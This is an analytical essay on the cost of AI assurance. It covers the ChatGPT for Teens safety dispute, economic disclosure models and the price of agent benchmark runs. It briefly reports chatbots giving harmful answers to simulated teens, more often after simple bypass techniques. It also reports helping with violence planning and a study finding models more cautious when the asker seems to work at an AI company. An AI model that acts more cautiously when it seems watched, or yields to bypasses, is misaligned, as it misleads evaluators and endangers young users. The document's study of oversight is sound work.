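# The cost of AI assurance and who can afford to contest powerful AI systems

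## What assurance is and who might contest an AI system

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) make claims about their systems, such as that a chatbot refuses to help plan a shooting or that a recruitment tool treats applicants alike. AI assurance is the work of producing evidence that lets other people judge whether such claims are true. The term comes from accountancy. The UK government, in *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), divides the work into measuring how a system performs, evaluating its risks and communicating the results. Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, emphasises argument in *Assurance of artificial intelligence and autonomous systems*. It describes assurance as gathering evidence, often from different parties, and arranging it logically so that a decision maker knows how much confidence a system deserves. On that view, test results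 are not enough on their own, because somebody still has to show what they imply for the claim.

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, such as putting a fixed list of questions to a chatbot and scoring the answers. Red-teaming is a deliberate search for ways in which a system fails or people can misuse it. If the system refuses a request, for example, the red-teamer rewords it and tries again. An audit is a structured check of a system or a company against stated criteria, and may include evaluations, interviews and a review of company records. The UK government gives the example of an imaginary firm that has built an AI tool to sift job applicants. An outside auditor agrees the scope with the firm's staff, obtains data and access to the tool, measures which applicants get through, and finds that the tool favours people who live in a certain area. Home addresses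 may correlate with ethnicity, age or disability, so the firm may be discriminating unintentionally.

The meanings of "audit" and "assurance" vary. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (January 2026) uses "audit" for checks of the technology and "assurance" for checks of technology and process together, partly because "audit" suggests punishment after something has gone wrong. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "audit" for a more demanding check, in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify the safety and security claims of the companies that build the most capable models, and assess those companies' practices against relevant standards. *AI System Evaluations* (2024), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, sets a more modest minimum, recommending that audits at least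 be able to validate claims about a system's performance and limitations. The agency also records a worry about "audit-washing", in which a company uses weak criteria to make a system look better than it is.

### One claim, from statement to challenge

An AI developer might claim that its model will not help a teenager with self-harm. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of settings, prompts and classifiers that ChatGPT turns on for accounts it links to 13- to 17-year-olds. OpenAI used softer wording than "will not" on its help pages, where it described safeguards "to help reduce exposure to sensitive or potentially harmful content". It also offered parents safety notifications in limited high-risk situations.

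To challenge a claim like that, people first have to turn it into a test that a product can fail. The Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, set a pass mark of 95% on five severe harms. It had run a set of prompts on ChatGPT in July and early August, and after the launch it ran the same prompts again on the same kinds of accounts, more than 4,000 prompts in all. Repeating the test let the institute see what the new mode had changed, although the results would also reflect any other updates OpenAI made in those weeks.

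The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October, found that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay but fell below the pass mark on three of the five severe harms. The chatbot also failed to point teenagers to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where testers thought it should have. Testers talked openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert reached the parent. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and called on OpenAI to pause marketing it.

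OpenAI disputed both the method and the findings, as Fried (2026) reported in *Not safe for kids*. The company said much of the alert testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. Both explanations fit what the testers saw, because an account with weeks of history has also had weeks to finish linking. A tester could separate them at little expense by linking a new account and waiting a few days before starting the conversation. The dispute over crisis support is harder for an outsider to settle. OpenAI cited its own larger-scale data, which showed more hotline resources appearing for under-18 users. The company holds those data, and referrals could rise while a quarter of the cases that call for one were still missed. In a third dispute, the institute counted it as a failure that teenagers could leave the study mode their parents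 had scheduled, and OpenAI replied that it had designed the feature that way. More testing will not resolve this disagreement, because it depends on what the company led parents to expect.

In November another nonprofit tested the same promises and got a worse result. The Center for Countering Digital Harm (other reports call it the Center for Countering Digital Hate, or CCDH) judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children harmful, and 82% once its researchers used simple bypass techniques, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The difference between the two figures is roughly the difference between an evaluation and red-teaming. The group also reported that ChatGPT had recommended ways to self-harm, whereas Common Sense Media's testers found that it generally did not give such instructions. Both findings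 can be true, because a failure rate depends on which prompts a tester chooses and what the tester counts as harmful. For the same reason, the 41% figure doesn't estimate how often real teenagers receive harmful answers. It is still strong evidence against any absolute promise that ChatGPT "will not" do something, since testing can disprove such a promise with one confirmed failure but can never prove it.

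### Who does the checking

The developer knows its system best and can test it before anyone else sees it, but it also wants to release it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside AI companies to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. Tests by a developer's own staff may also have a subtler bias. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The answers tended to be more cautious when that person seemed to work at an AI company. The effects were small on average, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), but they could make a model look more cautious in a developer's own tests than it is with other users.

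A developer may also hire an outside firm, which has less stake in the launch and often has skills the developer lacks. But the developer chooses the firm, pays it and writes much of the contract. Brundage and colleagues found that the public can rarely see the terms of such work, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and outcome of assessments of non-public material. Someone who reads only the published summary may be unable to tell what the firm had to leave out.

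An independent evaluator is a person or body that tests a system it did not build and can reach and publish its own findings. It can meet this definition while taking money from the companies whose products it tests. The Youth AI Safety Institute, for example, discloses that it takes funding from the makers of some of the technologies it rates, and states that it alone controls what it publishes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds that evaluators can also be independent while working inside AI companies. In September 2026 he proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who would have access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies,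 objected to the proposal that Anthropic could redact sensitive material, even though Amodei had ruled out redacting a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Whether an embedded evaluator counts as independent will depend on how a company uses its power to redact when a finding is unfavourable.

Access also affects what a checker can learn. With black-box access, a checker sees only a system's inputs and outputs, as any customer does. White-box access extends to the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the values it computes while processing an input). According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators have only black-box access.

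Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", graded by how much an auditor has to take on trust. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides at the lowest level, and has seen enough to rule out serious deception by the company at the highest. They consider the lowest level the peak of current practice and the top two not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, so even a good audit today leaves room for doubt.

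### Who might contest a system, and what they could achieve

Contesting an AI system means challenging a claim about it, or a decision someone made with it, using evidence that others must answer. Challengers differ in what compels others to answer them and in what they can win.

Government institutes can act earliest. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. A bad enough result could delay a release, but companies take part in outside assessment voluntarily, so they decide whether to wait.

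Rival firms have the skills, computing power and commercial motive to look for faults in each other's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed the safety of each other's systems and made the exercise public. Other testing between competitors is less open. Contractors for Meta reportedly used fake teen accounts to try high-risk prompts on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI (Ticong, 2026, *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*). A rival can embarrass a competitor into correcting a claim, or keep the results to itself and improve its own product.

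Nonprofit evaluators, academics and journalists work mostly through publicity. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, has reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Academics can challenge the measurement itself, for instance by showing that a benchmark doesn't measure the ability it is supposed to. Journalists can bring an audience to tests like one in which CNN reporters and CCDH researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and asked ten chatbots for help planning violence. On average, the chatbots helped about three-quarters of the time, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*. Anthropic's Claude consistently refused, and CCDH used that to argue that the others could have too. Meta told CNN that it had put in a "fix", which it did not describe, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models, according to *Ai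 chatbots investigation help teens plan violence*. Checking whether Meta's fix worked would require running the test again.

Regulators and courts can compel companies to answer. Regulators set rules and may check that companies follow them. State governments can also sue, as Oregon did in November 2026, when it accused OpenAI of endangering children and misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety. The nonprofit CCDH says its earlier research is helping Oregon's case. If so, a state with the power to demand OpenAI's internal records is using evidence gathered from outside the company. A court can award damages or order a company to change what it does only after somebody brings a case and proves it.

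Workers and other affected people usually want something narrower. A rejected job applicant wants the decision reversed or compensation, and may not care how the tool performs in general. The UK government's AI principle of "contestability and redress" holds that users and affected third parties should, where appropriate, be able to contest a harmful AI decision or outcome. But one rejection looks much like any other, so the imaginary applicant who lives in the wrong area would need figures on all the other applicants, which the employer holds. Brundage and colleagues make the same complaint about the most advanced systems, whose effects fall on people with "little ability to scrutinize or contest" them. Employees of AI companies are better placed because they may know that a public statement is false. They can report it to a government agency if they trust the law to protect them.

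### What it takes to mount a challenge

Testing an AI system takes computing power, because testers run the model many times and often run other models to grade the answers. It also takes people to design the tests, write material that was not in the model's training data and judge the results. Many claims require testers with specialist knowledge of biology, computer security or adolescent psychology, and Chiodo argues that an audit team needs to match the development team role for role. Testers also have to negotiate for access and wait for it. Those who work without permission run a legal risk, which is why Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for research done in good faith. A dispute that reaches court also means paying lawyers and expert witnesses, possibly for years. Brundage and colleagues expect the cost of an audit to rise with the level of assurance sought, and automation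 to remove only part of that cost.

The dispute over ChatGPT for Teens only partly supports the conclusion that oversight power belongs to whoever can pay these costs, namely AI companies, rich governments and a few well-funded evaluators. Two nonprofits challenged one of the world's largest AI companies through accounts of the kind any family could open. They could not get OpenAI's own record of when hotline messages appeared, and a larger budget would not have changed that. Permission to look, authority to require an answer and demand for the results may therefore matter more than money. Pooled funding, public testing facilities and shared tools should let more people contest AI systems if cost is the main barrier. If the barrier is permission and authority, the same money could produce many more tests that companies are free to ignore. How far does the cost of assurance determine who holds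 oversight power, and how much of that cost can people lower or share?

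## How the cost of proof decides who can offer it

Economists have asked since the 1970s when a seller who knows a product's quality will pay to prove it to buyers who don't. Their models leave out much of what makes AI hard to test, but they are useful for separating a company's problem from an outsider's. A company that wants to prove its system reliable weighs the cost of proof against the extra sales. An outsider who wants to show that the system is unreliable has no extra sales to weigh against the cost.

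### When a seller will pay for proof

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a case in which proof is free. A monopolist sells boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number in each box and cannot lie about it, but may be vague or say nothing. If the seller states that a box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven". Buyers treat a box with no label as empty. Every seller with any apples therefore does best to state the true number.

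In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but cannot falsify them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. The buyer can do this only if they can tell that something is missing. If a developer runs fifty evaluations and publishes thirty, customers who don't know about the other twenty cannot hold them against it. Grossman's result also requires claims that a third party can check cheaply. He contrasts the weight of a diamond with a doctor's boast of being "the best ulcer doctor in the world". A developer's claim that its model is safe is more like the doctor's boast, because it is hard to check cheaply.

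Jovanovic and Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to these models in the early 1980s. In a simple version, the quality of AI firms, q, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Buyers pay in proportion to the quality they expect, so a firm with a market of size s earns sq if they know its quality. Certification costs a fixed amount, c, and reveals q exactly. Buyers can see the size of a firm's market, but they can't see its quality unless it certifies.

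Let t be the quality at which a firm earns the same whether it certifies or stays silent. Better firms certify, so the silent firms have qualities between 0 and t, with an average of t/2. A firm at t earns st − c if it certifies and st/2 if it stays silent. Setting the two equal gives st/2 = c, so t = 2c/s.

When certification costs c = 0.2, a firm with market size s = 1 stays silent if its quality is below 0.4, while a firm with s = 10 stays silent only below 0.04. Suppose one firm of each size has a quality of 0.39. Either would earn 0.2 by staying silent. The small firm would earn 0.39 − 0.2 = 0.19 by certifying, so it stays silent. The large firm would earn 3.9 − 0.2 = 3.7, so it certifies. Buyers therefore learn the quality of only the large firm's product, although the two products are equally good. A firm whose market is smaller than 0.4 never certifies, even if its product is perfect.

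*Three Ceilings* (2026) applies similar reasoning to audit certificates and to system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a model. It concludes that disclosure only partly sorts the market, because high-quality sellers will disclose but the others will remain indistinguishable from one another.

The large firm's advantage depends on the cost being fixed. If certification cost a fifth of each firm's market, so that c = 0.2s, firms of every size would stay silent below 0.4. The cost of a real audit probably falls between these two cases. A product with more uses needs more tests, but a biologist who checks a model for dangerous knowledge charges the same whether the model has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

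### Why large companies stay silent anyway

In the dispute over ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI relied on internal data about crisis referrals that outsiders could not examine. The price of an audit probably doesn't explain this, since by these figures the largest AI companies could afford to prove nearly everything they say.

One possibility is that c includes much more than the auditor's fee. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) also counts the harm a company may suffer when regulators, customers or competitors use what it reveals, and this harm can be greater for larger companies. Another possibility, from Dye (1985), is that buyers don't know whether the seller has any information to disclose. A developer that never ran a test then looks the same as one that ran it and disliked the result, and a developer may even prefer not to run the test. Evidence about a changing system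 also goes out of date. In the model of *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), sellers with fresh observations pay to certify them and those with stale ones stay silent. The same could happen with AI products that developers update every few weeks.

Firms may still disclose when proof is costly. Bertomeu and colleagues show that every firm may disclose despite a fixed cost if disastrous quality is common enough, because buyers then punish silence heavily. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) finds that full disclosure can also occur with small costs when buyers read the evidence imperfectly. The fixed-cost model also fits data on company earnings forecasts badly. Bertomeu and colleagues found that companies disclosed a good deal of bad news, which they should have withheld if they all faced the same known cost. The formula 2c/s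 is therefore a better guide to who finds proof expensive than to who will offer it.

All of these models also assume that buyers draw the right conclusions from limited information. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) put people in a simulated market where, over ten rounds, they could delegate decisions to one of ten AI systems. Without information about quality, participants used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. Showing participants each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, helped them avoid bad systems, enough to offset a doubling of the number of bad ones. Even with full information, participants were too cautious, delegating only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. The study suggests that buyers are poor at the kind of inference on which Grossman's and Milgrom's results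 depend. However, the experimenters decided what to disclose, so it does not test how people react when a company chooses to hide something.

### The outsider's gamble

A developer can test its own system at internal cost and with white-box access, and it needs many of the tests anyway to build the product. An outsider usually gets black-box access at list price. If that price includes a profit margin, part of the outsider's budget goes to the company it is challenging. The developer can also look at its own results before deciding whether to pay for certification, whereas the outsider has to pay before knowing whether there is anything to find.

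An outsider who cares only about personal gain will contest a system if pg > k, where p is the chance of success, g is the gain from success and k is the cost. For example, suppose a rejected job applicant suspects that a recruitment tool discriminates by neighbourhood. Testing the tool costs $50,000, the applicant has a 20% chance of proving the discrimination, and success would bring them $30,000. Their expected gain is only $6,000, so they give up. But correcting the tool might be worth a total of $5 million to the people it would otherwise reject unfairly. The expected public gain is then $1 million, twenty times the cost of the test.

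People may bring too many challenges or too few. Shavell (1981), in *The Social versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit*, pointed out that plaintiffs consider their own legal expenses but not the defendant's, which encourages too many lawsuits. They also ignore the good they do when a suit makes others more careful, which leads to too few. Shavell (1997), in *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive*, argued that such differences between private and social incentives also affect whether people settle and how much they spend on trials. People are most likely to bring too few challenges when an AI system does a little harm to each of many people and one correction would protect them all. A rival company trying to win customers could instead spend heavily on a challenge that does the public little good.

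The cost k can also be very low when a promise is absolute, because a single failure refutes it and finding one may take only an ordinary account and a few hours. Developers can respond by promising less. OpenAI, for example, promises only to reduce teenagers' exposure to harmful content. To contest that, a challenger would have to estimate from a sample how often bad answers occur, then compare that rate with what would have happened without the safeguards. Vaguer wording therefore makes a claim more expensive to contest. The sceptical buyers in Grossman's model would punish a developer for vagueness, but Erlei and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to expect that real buyers will.

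Reputation might make up for a small financial gain by increasing g. A researcher who exposes a famous company's mistake may get a better job, and a nonprofit may attract donors. The best evidence comes from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) examines the reported fraud cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. It finds that reputational incentives were generally weak, except for journalists in large cases, while money helped to explain why employees came forward. Employees exposed 19% of the frauds, industry regulators 16% and the media 14%. It also finds that financial rewards in cases of fraud against the government encouraged detection without increasing frivolous suits.

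These figures cover only detected frauds, and fraud is easier to recognise than an unreliable AI system. Still, they suggest that publicity will draw challengers to the best-known chatbots, while obscure recruitment tools go unchallenged. Employees' prominence in the figures also suggests that the budget for tests may not be the main constraint, since an employee may already have the evidence.

### Evidence that everyone can use

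If ten applicants in the same position shared the $50,000 test, their combined expected gain would be $60,000, more than the test costs. But each would gain more by letting the other nine pay and then using the result. Published evidence is a public good because one person's use leaves just as much for others, and people who didn't pay can use it too. Insurers, regulators, rival evaluators and companies that buy AI systems have the same incentive to free-ride, since they can all read a published evaluation for free.

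*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) explains why private producers spend too little on benchmarks, the standard tests that people use to compare models. Society should keep spending on a benchmark until another dollar adds only a dollar of value. A private producer who captures a fraction α of that value stops earlier, when another dollar adds only a dollar to its own share. Suppose a benchmark's value grows with the square root of spending, so that quadrupling the budget doubles the value. A producer who captures a fifth of the value will then spend only α² = 4% of what would be best for society.

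Companies pay for benchmarks anyway, because a good score brings customers and prestige. But the same motive leads them to favour tests on which their own models do well. Esposito and Zhang argue that this temptation grows as scores matter more and as companies gain influence over test design. Self-interest would therefore leave the public with the wrong tests, in addition to the shortage caused by free-riding.

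Benchmarks also differ from ordinary public goods because publication can ruin them. Once the questions are public, developers may train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores become a weaker measure of ability. Esposito and Zhang propose keeping live questions private while publishing how the producer chose and governs them. This protects the test but requires outsiders to take more on trust.

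### Checking as the scarce resource

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the argument from benchmarks to the whole economy. They expect computing power to keep making it cheaper for AI to do a task, while the cost of checking the work remains tied to human time. In their model, the cost of checking equals an expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes to find out whether the work was right, divided by the expert's experience. Experience makes checking faster but also raises wages, so an expert who works twice as fast but charges three times as much per hour costs 50% more per check.

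Some claims about AI take far longer to check than others. A tester can see within seconds whether a chatbot has given a teenager instructions for self-harm. Finding out whether years of conversation with it damage teenagers' mental health could take a decade, and the tester cannot answer that question by running more prompts.

Companies check a task only when checking costs less than they are willing to pay. Catalini and colleagues argue that this limit depends on what failure would cost the company. If the law is weak and harm falls on other people, the limit drops and companies use unchecked systems. Checking by one company also produces tools and precedents that others can use, so each has a reason to wait for another to do it.

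Where failure is expensive, Catalini and colleagues expect leading experts to gather in a few firms rich enough to insure the results. Thorough checking would then come from a "specialized oligopoly". They also expect established companies to benefit from their records of past disputes and failures, which make new cases cheaper to judge. A new evaluator would have to build such a record from nothing.

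This is a theory of where costs may lead, and it includes no measurements of them. The oligopoly is less likely in fields where checking work is much easier than doing it, and Catalini and colleagues give mathematical proofs as an example. They also note that when developers publish a model's weights, any capable outsider can test a safety claim without relying on the company, although people who want to misuse the model benefit too. Using AI to check AI could lower the cost further, but they object that the checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks, so more checking may not find more errors.

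### Who has to prove what

When nobody has convincing evidence, the outcome depends on who was supposed to provide it. Suppose establishing a fact about an AI system would cost its developer $20,000 and an outsider $200,000. If outsiders must prove harm, the product stays on sale until one of them can raise the $200,000. If the developer must prove safety, the same fact costs a tenth as much to establish, and any remaining doubt keeps the product off the market. Courts have their own rules for shifting the burden of proof, but the economic case for putting it on the party with cheaper evidence is simple.

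However, compulsory proof hits small developers hardest. If every firm in the certification model had to certify before selling, a firm would leave the market when its revenue, sq, was less than the cost of certification, c. The small firm would leave if its quality was below 0.2, and the large firm only if its quality was below 0.02. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, argued that even a free market produces more disclosure than is good for society. This can happen in the certification model because certification changes what buyers pay without improving any product. Jovanovic cautioned that the result seems to depend on the assumption that sellers cannot misrepresent quality. The case against compulsory proof is considerably weaker for AI, because AI companies can misrepresent quality and their systems may harm people who never chose to buy them.

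Checking every claim would be wasteful, however. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers an owner whose firm has an uncertain income and an investor who can learn that income only through a costly audit. Without audits, the owner would always claim to be unable to pay. Under the best fixed rule, the owner makes a set payment in good times and is audited only when claiming to be unable to pay it. A bond works in much the same way, with bankruptcy as the audit.

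An AI company is usually tempted to report good news, unlike Townsend's owner, who is tempted to report bad news. The corresponding rule would be to audit claims that gain the company something, such as permission to release a model, and to accept admissions against its interest without an audit. A developer that admits its model could help someone make a weapon has little reason to lie.

Townsend also shows that random audits can do better than a fixed rule. Suppose a company would gain $1 million from a false safety claim and lose $10 million if an audit exposed it. Randomly auditing slightly more than one claim in ten is enough to make lying unprofitable, at about a tenth of the cost of auditing every claim. But Townsend assumes that audits always reveal the truth and that the owner has agreed to them in advance. Tests of AI systems can miss failures, and most outsiders have no contract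 or law that lets them demand an audit, even if they could pay for it.

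## What it costs to run the tests

Testing a claim about an AI system can cost anywhere from a few hundred dollars to millions, depending on the claim. The cost varies with how many tasks the tester sets, how long the system is allowed to work on each one and how often the tester repeats it. Townsend's model, by contrast, assumes that every audit costs the same.

### How the bill adds up

AI companies charge software developers by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Tokens the model writes cost more than tokens it reads. In April 2026, researchers in the EvalEval Coalition published a collection of testing costs, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10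 and $0.40.

Tests that consist of single questions are cheap to run even at the higher prices. If each exchange in the Youth AI Safety Institute's test of ChatGPT for Teens used 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, 4,000 exchanges would cost $210 at Opus 4.1's prices and $1.20 at Gemini 2.0 Flash's. A nonprofit with enough money to hire someone to write the prompts can also afford to run them.

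Agents cost far more. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser and reading the result of each step before it chooses the next. An agent run is one complete attempt at one task. The bill for a test is roughly:

cost = tasks × repetitions × steps per run × tokens per step × price per token + grading

Each step of a run usually uses more tokens than the last, because the model rereads the record of everything it has done so far. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, 400 of which the model writes. Over 50 steps the model reads 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 50,000 tokens, or about 1.3 million. Over 100 steps it reads about 5 million, so doubling the length of the run nearly quadruples its cost. At Opus 4.1's prices, the 50-step run costs about $20.60, and a test of 100 tasks, each run five times, costs about $10,300. The same test costs $68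 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Many AI companies charge less for text that the model has just read, which lowers both figures.

Grading costs almost nothing when a computer can check the answer, such as whether a program works. When the answer needs judgement, grading can cost more than running the agent. In PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark, an agent tries to reproduce 20 AI research papers from scratch, and a second model marks the attempts against 8,316 criteria. According to Hugging Face's article, the agent's tokens cost about $400 per paper with OpenAI's o1, or $8,000 in all. Grading all 20 attempts with the small model o3-mini adds $1,320. Grading them with o1 would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in all, about twice as much as the runs.

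### What evaluators have paid

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that tests agents under shared conditions and records the cost, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs. The runs covered nine models and nine benchmarks and cost an average of $1.84 each. An independent researcher who repeated much of the work spent $46,000.

Costs vary widely around the average. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require an assistant to search the web and read files, one pass through all the tasks cost between $7.80 and $2,829. The variation comes partly from the model's price and partly from the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and controls its input at each step. In another project, which spent $22,000 comparing agent set-ups, the most expensive set-up cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on the same tasks.

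Spending more didn't reliably produce a better score. One agent scored 28.5% on GAIA for $2,828, and another scored 57.6% for $1,686. On a test of web browsing, one set-up scored 40% for $1,577 and another 42% for $171. A tester with little money therefore needs to know which set-up to choose, and the developer is more likely to know that already.

Some tests also need hardware that does not get cheaper when token prices fall. In MLE-Bench, another OpenAI benchmark, an agent enters 75 machine-learning competitions and spends 24 hours on each, training models as it goes. One pass takes 1,800 hours on a graphics processor, which Hugging Face prices at $2,700. The tokens for o1-preview bring the total to about $5,500, so a study of six models with three passes each would cost nearly $100,000. One pass of PaperBench costs about $9,500. OpenAI also made a version that costs less than half as much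 to run, but it doesn't check whether the agent's code runs.

Most of these figures are for a single run, but agents are inconsistent. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed on the same task in all eight runs. If every task had been equally hard and every run independent, the rate would have fallen to about 2% (0.6⁸). The agent must therefore have completed some tasks reliably and others rarely, which a single run can't show. Running the leaderboard's whole programme eight times would cost about $320,000 instead of $40,000, and running PaperBench eight times would cost about $76,000.

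Running a test eight times reduces the effect of luck on the score but doesn't correct flaws in the test. The leaderboard's researchers reported that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench.

For a developer that spent $50 million to $100 million training a model, another $320,000 adds less than 1% to the bill. Academics have far less to spend, and Hugging Face's article reports that one pass of GAIA can exceed a graduate student's annual travel budget. The article concludes that academic groups, journalists and even government institutes are now limited by money before technical ability. Its own figures support this for the most expensive agents and for repeated tests, but not for the cheapest runs, where a pass of GAIA costs less than the price of a lunch.

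### How many clean runs a claim needs

Benchmarks measure how often a system succeeds, but assurance often requires evidence that it almost never fails. The number of test runs needed for that evidence depends on how rare the failure is supposed to be.

Suppose a developer claims that its agent deletes a user's files by mistake in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. To support this claim with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough runs without a failure that an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have at most a 5% chance of matching them. An agent with failure rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n runs without a failure, and solving 0.999ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ≈ 2,995. In general, showing that the failure rate is below p at this confidence level takes about 3/p runs without a failure.

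At $1.84 a run, 3,000 runs cost about $5,500. Supporting a claim of fewer than 1 failure in a million takes 3 million runs without a failure, which cost about $5.5 million. That standard is reasonable for a popular product, since a system that handles 100 million tasks a day and fails once in a million still fails 100 times a day.

Testing the same claim costs much more when the tasks are longer. The last column of the table gives the highest cost in Hugging Face's article for a full pass of each benchmark, divided by the number of tasks and multiplied by 3,000. The benchmarks measure ability, not safety, so the column shows only what 3,000 runs of that length would cost.

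| Benchmark | What the agent does | Highest cost of one pass | Cost per task | 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | Analyses scientific data | $77 | $0.75 | $2,300 |
| Online Mind2Web | Carries out tasks on websites | $1,610 | $5.37 | $16,100 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces results from published papers | $510 | $11.33 | $34,000 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes faults in software | $1,600 | $32 | $96,000 |
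| MLE-Bench | Enters machine-learning competitions | $5,500 | $73 | $220,000 |
| PaperBench | Rebuilds AI research from scratch | $9,500 | $475 | $1.4 million |

These sums are minimums. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4,750 runs in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim, and must have planned for that possibility before testing. A good system can also fail the test by bad luck. An agent that deletes files once in 10,000 tasks, a tenth of the rate the developer claims, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 runs. If the developer wants the result for each of ten languages, it needs 30,000 runs, which cost $55,000. Repeating the original test after each monthly update costs about $66,000 a year.

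Contesting the claim is much cheaper if the claim is badly wrong. Suppose the agent actually deletes files once in 100 tasks. An outsider could buy 300 runs for $552 and would have an 80% chance of seeing two or more failures. If the agent were as good as the developer claims, that chance would be less than 4%, so two or more failures would be strong evidence against the claim, at a tenth of the cost of supporting it. The savings shrink as the claim gets closer to the truth. An outsider who suspects a failure rate of 1 in 500 needs thousands of runs, just as the developer does.

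The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the tester notices every failure. Testing 3,000 variations of one easy request reveals little about how the system handles the unusual request that causes damage. If a grading model misses half of the failures, 3,000 runs that look clean support only a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 500. If it wrongly reports a failure in 1% of clean runs, someone has to review about 30 false alarms.

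### Why a cheap test can miss an ability

Testers can save money by ending each run sooner, but they risk stopping an agent that would have succeeded with more time. Agents can use extra tokens to plan, check their work and try again. Researchers call the computation used this way test-time compute.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much difference a larger token budget makes. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than evaluators usually allowed on cybersecurity tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) then tested larger budgets in other fields. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI were given up to 398 tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Each run had a budget of 5 million to 30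 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, and the model could submit up to 999 answers. When the record of a run grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary. In half of the runs, the testers told the model whether each answer was right.

The benefit of a larger token budget varied by subject. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 percentage points to the average score. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, also rose about 12 points when the budget went from 64,000 tokens to 5 million. Scores on two software benchmarks rose only 1.3 and 0.3 points, because evaluators already give agents many millions of tokens on them. Scores on HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, barely rose even though its usual budget is only 16,000 tokens.

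The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on 12 problems and the gains differed widely between models. The scoring was also generous, since a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later gave a different one. Telling the model whether it was right accounted for much of the improvement on Humanity's Last Exam, where the gain was 15 points with this feedback and 8 without it. Such feedback is realistic for a hacker, who can see whether an attack has worked, but not for a patient asking for medical advice.

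Cybersecurity tests provide the clearest evidence that small token budgets make models look less capable than they are. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks in one suite only after using at least 10 million tokens. That is only about six tasks, but they include some of the hardest. AISI also runs a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

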